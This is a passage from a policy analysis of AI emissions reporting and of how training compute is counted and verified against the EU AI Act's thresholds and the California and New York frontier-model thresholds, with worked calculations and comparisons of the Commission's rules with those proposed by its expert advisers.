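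Even the supply-chain reports would not have included figures for individual models, because companies total their emissions by category. Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that technology companies' environmental reports have no line item for AI. A reader can't tell whether a data centre's emissions came from AI or from streaming video.

The EU still requires supply-chain emissions figures from companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, where climate change is material to them. Llopis-Garcia reports that revised standards, which apply from 2027, also require these companies to show emissions from purchased cloud and data centre services separately where relevant. This would help readers see how much a bank's cloud use emits, but the figure would combine its AI services with its databases and email.

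### Estimating bought AI services

To report AI services in that category, a company needs emissions data that its supplier seldom provides. Many companies instead multiply what they spent by the computer services industry's average emissions per unit of spending. Llopis-Garcia finds that this gives 1.7 to 12.3 times as much as an estimate based on tokens and hardware for the same purchase. It also gives the same result for an efficient model and a wasteful one at the same price.

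Llopis-Garcia's alternative has four tiers, so a customer can use whatever data it has: tokens, messages, software seats or, in Tier 1, only money spent. The method converts usage into tokens and multiplies them by a factor that covers the electricity for serving, hardware manufacture, data centre construction and a share of the final training runs. For a mid-sized model on a grid with average emissions, the factor is 0.039 kg of CO₂ equivalent per million billed tokens.

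A company looks up a factor by model name and region. The factors are based on measurements of 16 open models. The method puts each closed model in one of three classes, so two closed models in the same class and region get the same figure even if one uses twice the energy. The estimated emissions from fifty programmers using AI coding agents for a year are 2.1 tonnes with a mid-class model and 8.3 tonnes with a frontier-class one.

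Llopis-Garcia says the method produces a figure that an auditor can trace, but acknowledges that nobody has tested its accuracy against metered energy. The method still seems reasonable for a company that buys AI and would otherwise have to use an industry average. It would be a poor choice for a developer documenting its own model, because the developer already knows the hardware and hours that the method has to estimate.

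CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range) estimates the energy use of individual closed models. Sustainable AI Group launched it in September 2026 after more than 2,400 test runs on over 20 open models with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The researchers varied the hardware, the batching and how the models were spread over chips. As Llopis-Garcia describes it, CLEER matches each closed model to the five most similar open ones and uses the closed model's published speed to estimate its energy per token.

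Response speed is an indirect clue to a model's energy use. A company can make replies faster by putting fewer requests in each batch, which raises the energy per token, or by using newer chips, which usually lowers it. Two models with the same speed could therefore use quite different amounts of energy.

Gemini needs another approach because Google runs it on its own chips, whose energy outsiders can't measure. CLEER bases its Gemini estimates on the accelerator energy Google published for its median prompt. That figure is an average for one unnamed model from May 2025, so any mistake in matching it to a current Gemini model would carry over to the estimates. Because the estimates rely on Google's own figure, they also can't serve as an independent check on Google.

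The results still show that the choice of model can change the estimated energy for the same task more than 30-fold. In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy. If these estimates are right, dividing emissions among AI models by list price, as Google Cloud does among SKUs, would rank a fair number of them in the wrong order.

If a company's own measurements were trustworthy, Sustainable AI Group would use those measurements in place of its estimates. Its chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap (*Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?*, 2026) he hoped companies that thought the estimates were wrong would "prove it with some actual data". When CLEER launched, no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use.

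Metered energy figures for individual models seem to be missing for two reasons. When a developer rents its machines, the cloud company has the meter readings and the developer knows which model was running, so neither can calculate a metered figure alone. They could combine their records, but no law requires cloud companies to give customers a figure for each model.

Google has both sets of records for Gemini. It calculates an emissions rate for every SKU in every region, then adds up the results by product before showing them to customers, which it says makes the reported numbers more reliable. Publishing the SKU rates would not be enough, because they depend on list prices. The average energy per prompt that Google calculated for each model in the Gemini app would be much closer to what a regulator needs.

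## Counting training compute for the EU and US thresholds

A developer that rents its machines can calculate its training compute from the machine-hours, the chips' peak speed and an estimate of utilisation, without the cloud company's meters. Idle machines add nothing to the total. Deciding which operations belong to the model is harder, and the decision can put the same model above or below a legal threshold.

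### The thresholds

The EU has two training-compute thresholds. Under the lower one, set out in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The test is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

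The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition, after the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the original. The original also required a compute cost above $100 million and covered smaller models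 distilled from a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor signed the change in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where | H100-hours at 50% utilisation | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU | 56,000 | Technical documentation, including energy |
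| 10^25 | EU | 5.6 million | Notification and risk assessment |
| 10^26 | California, New York | 56 million | Published transparency reports and incident reports |

The state laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law's definition covers synthetic data or merged models, or includes a formula or a margin of error, so a developer close to 10^26 has to settle those questions itself. The Commission's guidelines contain the most detailed public counting rules. They don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

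### Two formulas

Providers can estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's design. The hardware formula is C = N × L × H × U, or chips × seconds × peak speed × average utilisation. The annex to the guidelines works through several unnamed models. One of them, Model H, is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 GPUs. With a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the calculation is:

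370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission's printed figure of 6.5 × 10^23 is an error, but it makes no difference because the correct figure for Model H is also far above 10^23 and far below 10^25.

The utilisation figure matters much more. At 20% utilisation, Model H would have taken 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A provider that mistakenly entered the share of time its chips were busy as utilisation, which was nearly 100% for BLOOM, would double its estimate of Model H's compute to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

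A chip's peak speed, in operations per second, is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally. A training run that uses 8-bit numbers therefore has about twice the compute of a 16-bit run that keeps the same chips equally busy for the same time.

The design formula needs no hardware records:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Model A in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. It has nearly four times as many parameters as Model H but used about a ninth as much compute in training.

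The Commission offers this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters at a time, P should include only the active ones, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the Joint Research Centre. In their test on Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 6% below a detailed calculation that allowed for long texts.

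### What the 30% margin can hide

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the model may be above the 10^25 threshold even though the provider has followed the guidelines and has no duty to notify. The same is true of any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. Conversely, a model reported at 1.4 × 10^25 could be just below the threshold.

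The margin makes sense before training, when the provider has to estimate compute from a plan. Providers must make that estimate before the large pre-training run and, if it is below 10^25, keep monitoring the total. The margin is harder to justify once a run has finished and the provider has logs. The Commission could catch most models that exceed 10^25 but are estimated below it by asking for notification whenever the top of the estimated range passes 10^25, but some providers would then have to notify it of models that were below the threshold.

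An estimate made without measuring utilisation may not meet the 30% margin. Language models typically train at 20–60% utilisation, and a provider that assumes 50% stays within the margin only if the true figure is between 35% and 65%.

The choice of formula can also decide whether a model crosses the EU's 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues compared the two formulas for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. At that ratio, a model could be estimated at 8 × 10^24 by one formula and 1.12 × 10^25 by the other, and the Commission lets the provider choose between them. The experts would require both estimates and take their geometric mean, about 9.5 × 10^24 here, but their annex recommends the harmonic mean, which would give 9.3 × 10^24.

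### Two meanings of training compute

The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. When the question is whether a model passes 10^25 floating-point operations, it means cumulative compute, which in principle includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The broader meaning comes from recital 111 of the Act, which lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

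The cumulative total also includes the compute behind any existing weights (trained parameters) that the developer built into the model. It leaves out:

- tests of the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- exploratory research that improved the model only through what people learned from it;
- the training of a parent model whose knowledge the developer distilled into a smaller one;
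- the training of helper models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeated calculations that a developer does only to save memory.

The exclusion for research can remove a lot, since development took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3.

The form has a field for training compute, which follows Annex XI's requirement to document "the computational resources used to train the model". The guidelines define the term for their own thresholds and don't mention the form, so a provider could reasonably enter either total. Stating which one it used would be safest.

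### Synthetic data

The Commission and its expert advisers disagree most about text that one model generates to train another. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also has a 400-billion-parameter model generate 10 trillion tokens and trains the smaller model on the best trillion, which adds 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because it needs only forward passes, which use two operations per parameter for each token.

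| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training only (the experts' rule) | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Training and writing the text that the developer kept | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| Training and writing all the text (the Commission's rule for private data) | 1.46 × 10^25 |
| Training only (the Commission's rule for public data) | 6.6 × 10^24 |

The Commission counts the compute used to generate the discarded text because the developer could not have selected the best tenth without producing the rest. In this example, that compute puts the model over the threshold.

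Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate any text that other models could learn from. They compare such text to human writing, which takes no compute, and argue that a company that makes its own data should not be worse off than one that buys it. They add that nobody can reliably audit a dataset for synthetic text or identify the model that wrote it. They also note that the compute behind one kept sample depends on how many the developer threw away, which could be nine or ninety-nine.

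Their rule does count the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on it took about 10^11, some 500 times less. The moves suited the program's level at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model. Much of the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models works similarly, so both rules would count the compute a model uses to generate answers during that training.

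The Commission's position seems better supported by the law, because recital 111 names synthetic data generation, as the experts acknowledge. It also fits the purpose of the threshold, since carefully filtered text can improve a model a great deal. But the Commission's exception for public data creates an odd incentive, because the developer in the example could publish its trillion tokens and cut its total by more than half without changing the model. The Commission made the exception because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data, but that reason doesn't apply to data the developer generated itself.

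The rule is also hard to follow for private data that a developer has bought, because the seller may not reveal how much text it discarded. If a provider trains on old conversations with its chatbot, its own model wrote part of that text, so a literal reading of the rule could count the compute used to serve those customers as training compute. The guidelines don't address this case.

### Models built from other models

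When a developer averages the weights of several trained models, or starts a new model from existing weights, the Commission adds the training compute of all the weights that went in. Erben and colleagues agree in part, but they would count a base shared by two merged models only once, then add the training unique to each.

The experts disagree with the Commission about how to count compute for a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models. If a developer combines ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission counts 2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The experts would count only the largest component, 2 × 10^24, plus any further training, because they think the combined model mostly uses abilities its components already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and suggest that regulators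 reconsider if that happens.

| Item | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reusable synthetic text | Counts if the data are private | Does not count |
| Answers generated during reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Models joined into a mixture of experts | Sum of all components | Largest component |
| Training a distillation parent | Does not count | Does not count |
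| Training a reward model | Does not count | Does not count if the model stays fixed |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count |
| Small operations | No minimum size | No detailed tracking below 20% of the total |

The Commission's approach to combined models overstates the capability of the resulting model, because the benefits of merging grow more slowly than the compute. It is still the safer default for a legal test, because a provider whose compute is overcounted can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, while the Commission may never notice a model whose compute is undercounted.

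The last row is meant to spare developers paperwork. The experts suggest 20% because it is about the size of the error that remains after averaging the two formulas. The authorities could still ask for details of a smaller operation, and they might want to because even a small one can improve a model. The experts give the example of Tülu 405B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B. One late training step, which taught the model which answers people prefer, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the total, and raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

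### A cluster shared with other work

Suppose a developer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days and the chips run at 40% of their peak speed on average. The hardware formula gives 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. If a tenth of those operations belonged to another model, or to evaluations of this one, the model's total falls to 9.2 × 10^24 and the developer no longer has a duty to notify.

The subtraction is legitimate, and easy if the scheduler gave each job whole GPUs. The developer applies the formula to each period in which the number of chips was constant and adds the results. If two programs share a GPU, their utilisation can't be separated. If they also use different number formats, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smaller format, which may overstate the compute.

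Hardware records also do not separate activities within a single job. If a program alternates between training and testing the model, the GPU log shows one stream of work. The design formula makes the activities easier to separate, because the developer can calculate the operations for each one from the tokens processed. The experts still prefer hardware records for regulation because these reveal less about the model's design. However, they had warned that every exclusion in the definition makes such records harder to use, and the Commission's list of exclusions has this effect.

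With complete job records, an auditor could assign nearly all of a shared cluster's operations to individual programs, so disputes would be about what each program was for.

### One base model and many releases

For compute, the Commission treats products such as Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct as one model, so the base model's training doesn't have to be split between them as it does in energy accounting. In the Commission's view, a model starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the same provider later develops from that run, even after release. The provider counts the base model's training compute once and adds the compute used for the later training of every version.

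This rule prevents a provider from presenting each update as a new model with a small compute total. But it can also add together work that never went into a single set of weights. If a provider makes ten specialised versions of a base model, each using 3% of the base's compute, the total rises by 30%, although no version has had more than 3% extra training. The guidelines don't specify whether separate branches should be added together. Counting the base plus the branch that used the most compute would better describe the most capable version.

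It is also unclear how to count compute for distilled models. The Commission leaves the large model's training compute out of the distilled model's total, but it also lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small model with its own pre-training run seems to be a new model. If a provider instead makes the small model by cutting down and retraining the large one, the rule on existing weights would add the large model's compute to the total.

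A model that is trained continuously will eventually cross the threshold, even if each update is small. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider spends another 3 × 10^23 each month on updates. The total passes 10^25 in the seventh month, when the model may already have been on sale for half a year. The Commission expects providers to keep a running total and notify it when they know that the total will cross the threshold.

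A provider could object that recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". The Commission's broad view of a model's life goes beyond that phrase, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. The Commission's reading seems right for a product that changes every month, because otherwise a provider could release a model early and leave the rest of its training uncounted. Erben and colleagues suggest that in such cases the provider should notify when it commits to a training plan that will pass the threshold within a set period.

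### When another company modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The test is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used a fixed threshold. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047*.

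A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has to use a third of the relevant EU threshold instead.

| Original model's compute (FLOP) | One-third test | Test if the figure is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For the model in the middle row, a company that does not know the original training compute becomes a provider at a fiftieth of the compute that would otherwise be required. Original developers who keep this figure secret therefore shift a burden onto their customers. This should rarely happen with open models, because anyone can read the number of parameters from the weights and estimate the training compute if the developer has stated how many tokens it used.

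The one-third test also leaves a gap near 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company takes a model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own training. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the new model's cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25. The company added only 22%, so it isn't a provider and has no duty to notify. The original developer didn't do the extra training and has nothing new to report. This can happen with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding less than a third. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that one of them had changed the model significantly.

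In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A company that adds 10^25 operations to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 doesn't appear to qualify, because its own training is below the threshold. The rule is clear, and it exempts almost every company that fine-tunes models, including some that might make a dangerous model more dangerous. The EU would treat the same company as a provider if it added more than a third of the original model's training compute.

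### Whether the EU will raise its threshold

The EU's 10^25 threshold was still in force in the July 2026 text of the Act, and the Commission does not appear to have revised its counting rules by early December. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, apparently by mistake, since the Commission issued them on 18 July 2025.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. By July 2025, France and Germany had pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, arguing that 10^25 includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced ones. Their projections of how many models would pass 10^25 by August 2026 were extremely uncertain,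 ranging from 25 to about 2,000.

There is also a case for keeping the threshold where it is or even lowering it. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so the models that just reach a fixed threshold become more capable each year. The experts respond that the Commission can individually designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. That works only if the Commission finds out about the model, and one purpose of a compute threshold is to bring capable models to its attention.

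The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 and put energy reporting aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, it had still not committed to an update, and observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

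Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would move the disputes over synthetic data and merged weights to larger models without resolving them. It would also exempt some open-source models from energy reporting. If a model under a free and open-source licence took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, its provider must now document an energy figure because the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. With a threshold of 10^26, the provider would no longer have to do so unless the Commission designated the model.

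## Checking a declared training compute figure

When a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model, it has decided which operations to count, chosen a formula and supplied every input. An official who wants to confirm that the model is below the EU's 10^25 threshold needs evidence that the provider did not create for the report, such as an electricity reading or an invoice for rented machines.

Erben and colleagues devote a chapter of their expert report to this problem. It covers methods for checking a figure that a provider has declared and methods for finding large undeclared training runs.

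| Method | Evidence | Who holds it | Can the AI Office demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the hardware and design estimates | Chips, hours and utilisation; parameters and tokens | The developer | Yes |
| Work out machine-hours from energy | Energy readings for the training run | The developer or the owner of the machines | Only what the provider has |
| Check cloud records | Bills, hardware set-up, network traffic | The cloud company | Only the provider's copies |
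| Identify large customers | Identity, ownership, purpose | The cloud company | No |
| Map large clusters | Chip sales, announcements, satellite images | Chip sellers, operators, the public | No |

### What the AI Office can ask for

*Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a model's provider for its documentation and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies. That seems broad enough to include utilisation logs, token counts and invoices. But the article does not mention requests to cloud companies, chip sellers or data centre owners.

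An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to correct a breach, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If hundreds of models pass the threshold, as the more aggressive projections cited by Erben and colleagues suggest, a team of that size needs checks that take hours rather than months.

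### Comparing the two formulas

The easiest check relies on the provider's own data. The provider estimates training compute once from its hardware and once from the model's design, and an official checks whether the two estimates agree.

The hardware estimate needs the number and type of chips, the hours they ran and their average utilisation. The design estimate needs the number of parameters and training tokens, which companies guard more closely. The experts would also like a formula for each training phase and documents that support its inputs. They suggest accepting averages instead of a log from every chip, because a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes.

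The check works well for Llama 3.1 405B. The simple design formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Training such models usually takes two to four months. If Meta's 16,384 H100s had trained this one for 60 days, at the short end of that range, the hardware formula would give 1.7 × 10^25 at 20% utilisation and 5.0 × 10^25 at 60%. All these figures are above 10^25, so an official could classify the model without knowing which was right.

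The same check is much weaker near the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two kinds of estimate usually agreed but could differ by up to a factor of two. Suppose a provider declares 8 × 10^24 and an official's own estimate is 1.5 × 10^25. The provider may have exceeded the 30% margin, or the gap may be a normal difference between the two methods. An outsider therefore cannot verify the figure to the precision the law requires.

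The experts propose treating a gap as evidence of non-compliance only when the figures differ by more than a factor of ten, which they consider implausibly large. That seems too generous. If a provider's hardware logs missed most of a run like Llama's, it might report 5 × 10^24 from hardware and 3.8 × 10^25 from the design. These differ by a factor of 7.6, so the gap wouldn't count as evidence of non-compliance, although the first figure is half the 10^25 threshold and the second is nearly four times it. The experts' two ways of averaging would also classify the model differently, since the geometric mean (1.4 × 10^25) is above the threshold and the harmonic mean (8.8 × 10^24) is below it.

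The experts' own data better support an alarm at a factor of three. They found an average gap of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. If the 0.68 is a standard deviation, few careful providers would report figures that differ by more than a factor of three. An official could also ask for the inputs whenever either estimate is above 5 × 10^24, because a factor of two could then put the model over the threshold.

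Anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters, which gives one input to the design formula. The weights don't record how many tokens the developer used, so an official would still need the training records to check that number. A dense model with 405 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion training tokens. Llama's figure implies nearly four times as many, so only a large error in the token count could put it on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP.

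Officials can start checking a compute figure before training begins. A provider that expects to pass the threshold has to send the Commission the information needed to demonstrate this. The experts recommend including the cluster's specifications for each phase, the utilisation measured in small test runs, and the shortest and longest planned duration. A planned run on 5,000 H100s for 50 to 70 days at 35% to 45% utilisation could use between 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. After training, the provider can replace each range with a measured value, so officials can see which assumptions changed.

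None of these comparisons can rule out deliberate misreporting, because the developer supplies most of the records.

### Why a GPU reading can't separate programs

The hardware formula assumes that the chips worked on one model. When two programs run on the same GPU, the chip's counters record only their combined activity.

Suppose two programs share an H100 that averages 50% utilisation for 1,000 hours. One trains a model in 16-bit numbers, and the other answers users' requests in 8-bit numbers. If the training program had done all the work, it would have performed 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, but it may have done only a tenth of that with the same utilisation reading. The experts' cautious rule applies the higher peak speed for 8-bit numbers to all the work. This gives 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, double the most that the training program could have done.

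The scheduler's log doesn't solve this, since it shows only that both programs held the chip. A developer could run each program on its own chips, but the experts warn that separating the work may slow communication between machines. The developer could also calculate the training program's operations from its tokens, but that would use the design formula again and leave the official with one estimate instead of two.

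Shared chips are probably rare in the largest training runs because memory is hard to manage when two programs use one chip. They matter more near the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A hundred H100s can reach it in about 23 days at 50% utilisation, and a university might well run such a job on a cluster where several users share GPUs.

### Working backwards from energy

Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating training compute from electricity use. The official divides the energy used in training by the power a chip draws while working to get chip-hours, then applies the hardware formula. The data could come from the energy figure that Annex XI requires or from wider corporate reports on environmental impact, if the figures are detailed enough. Company-wide totals are not detailed enough, and a provider that entered "N/A" on the EU form has supplied no energy figure.

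On the servers that Newkirk and colleagues measured, an H100 and its share of the server drew about 1.05 kW under stress. At that power, each MWh corresponds to about 950 chip-hours, or about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP at 50% utilisation. The estimate for a model also depends on the allocation rule. If the hall from the earlier example were ten times larger, Model A's working servers would use 6,000 MWh, which corresponds to a run just over the threshold.

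| What A's energy figure includes | Energy (MWh) | Chip-hours implied (millions) | Compute implied (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic energy only | 4,500 | 4.3 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Dynamic energy plus the baseline of occupied hours | 6,000 | 5.7 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus a share of idle capacity | 6,375 | 6.1 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| The same, multiplied by PUE | 7,650 | 7.3 | 1.30 × 10^25 |

Only the second row gives the right compute, because the chip power of 1.05 kW includes the server's baseline but not idle machines or cooling. Leaving out the baseline wrongly puts the model below the threshold. Adding idle capacity can wrongly put a model above it, because the calculation treats the energy used by idle machines as if it had been used for training. A model that took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to pass 10^25 if its developer added the same 6% share of idle energy.

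The official can correct for the rule if the provider describes it, which it can do in the form's method box. Two other errors are harder to remove. Power draw is a poor guide to utilisation, since Olmo 3's pretraining drew around 90% of the chips' rated power, while language models typically train at 20% to 60% of peak speed. Over that range, the same 6,000 MWh could correspond to between 4.1 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An energy figure may also include experiments that the compute total leaves out. For Olmo 3, that would raise the energy, and so the implied compute, about fivefold.

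Energy data can therefore reveal an error of a factor of ten or more in a declared compute figure. A run of 10^23 FLOP needs about 60 MWh on these servers, so a developer that declared 6,000 MWh for it would need to explain the difference. Energy data can't show whether a model is above or below 10^25 FLOP when its declared compute is close to that threshold.

### Cloud companies' records

When a developer rents its machines, the cloud firm keeps data for billing and performance monitoring, including how many chips the developer had, for how long, and how they were connected. Tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network for two months would suggest a large training run. The carbon tools these firms offer customers are much less useful here, since they don't report machine-hours for each model.

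Erben and colleagues describe two ways to turn the records into a compute budget. An official could multiply the chips' peak speed by the hours and an assumed utilisation, or get a more precise figure from data on the traffic within and between chips. Both methods give an upper bound, because the customer may have used some of the hours for other work.

An upper bound is useful if it is low enough. The table applies the peak speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers to the EU threshold and assumes that every hour went to one model.

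| H100-hours rented | What the hours imply for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Below 2.8 million | Under the threshold even at peak speed |
| 2.8 to 4.7 million | Over only if utilisation exceeded 60% |
| 4.7 to 14 million | Depends on utilisation |
| Above 14 million | Over at any utilisation above 20% |

A small developer could show that it was under the threshold with a single invoice for two million hours. For a developer in the third row, the official would need utilisation data, which the cloud company may not collect in the right form. If a developer rented three million hours from each of two companies, an official who saw only one company's records would place it in the second row, although its total of six million hours puts it in the third. With 8-bit numbers, the hour limits would be half as high.

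The legal difficulty is greater than the technical one. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU duty on cloud companies would need enforcement abroad or cooperation with countries such as the United States. They cite a paper on compute efficiency and the spread of AI capabilities for the 75%, but may have meant another paper with the same lead author, on trends in AI supercomputers. The figure also counts data centres, so it doesn't measure the share of AI training done outside Europe.

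As a fallback, the experts suggest that providers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof, though the cloud companies could refuse. This option looks stronger than the experts suggest, because Article 91 already lets the Commission ask a provider for the invoices and usage reports it has. That applies wherever the data centre is, since the duty falls on the company selling the model in the EU. A statement sent directly by the cloud company would be better evidence, but the AI Office can't compel one.

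### Finding runs that nobody declared

The AI Office can request information only from providers it knows about. To find others, the experts consider requiring cloud companies to identify customers with access to more than a set amount of compute, as anti-money-laundering rules require banks to do with their customers. The records might include the customer's corporate structure, its beneficial owners and what it wants the compute for. They would give the AI Office a list of companies to question, but no compute figure for any model.

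The United States tried a basic form of cloud reporting in 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers that trained highly capable models and to report the training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Act has no equivalent, and an EU scheme would face the same jurisdictional limits as a duty to hand over cloud records.

Officials could also map the large clusters and their owners. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Chip sellers could report big sales, and satellite images or power use could reveal unannounced sites. The experts regard such monitoring as intrusive and would keep it as a last resort.

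The revoked order also required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 50% utilisation, a cluster of that size passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 56 hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s takes 23 days, and companies would not have had to report it. Even 2,048 H100s, about as many chips as the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, would pass the threshold in less than four months. A reporting limit designed for the EU threshold would have to be far lower and would cover many clusters that never train a large model.

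Employees are another source. EU whistleblower protections cover reports of breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has launched a tool for receiving them. An employee may know that a run took place and roughly how long it lasted, which is enough to prompt a formal request.

### Developers that own their machines

A company that trains in its own data centre has no cloud supplier whose records an official could compare with its own.

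| Evidence | Rented machines | The developer's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Cloud contract | Chip seller's invoices |
| Hours used | Cloud bill | Developer's scheduler logs |
| Electricity | Cloud company's meters | Utility's bill for the site |
| Which model the hours belong to | Developer's job records | Developer's job records |

When a developer owns its chips, the outside evidence covers a whole site over a long period. xAI had 100,000 H100s running in Memphis by July 2024. In 90 days at 50% utilisation, a cluster like that performs 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 38 runs of 10^25. Chip invoices and electricity bills would show that xAI could have passed the threshold many times over, but not whether a particular model did. Google is harder to check because it designs its own chips, so a seller such as Nvidia has no record of them. For rented machines, the experts note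 that cloud records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company are closely tied.

Renting solves only part of the problem, however, because the last row depends on the developer's own records in both columns. An invoice can confirm that a company used six million chip-hours, but only the company's job records can show that five million of them went to one model and the rest to evaluations that the Commission's rules exclude.

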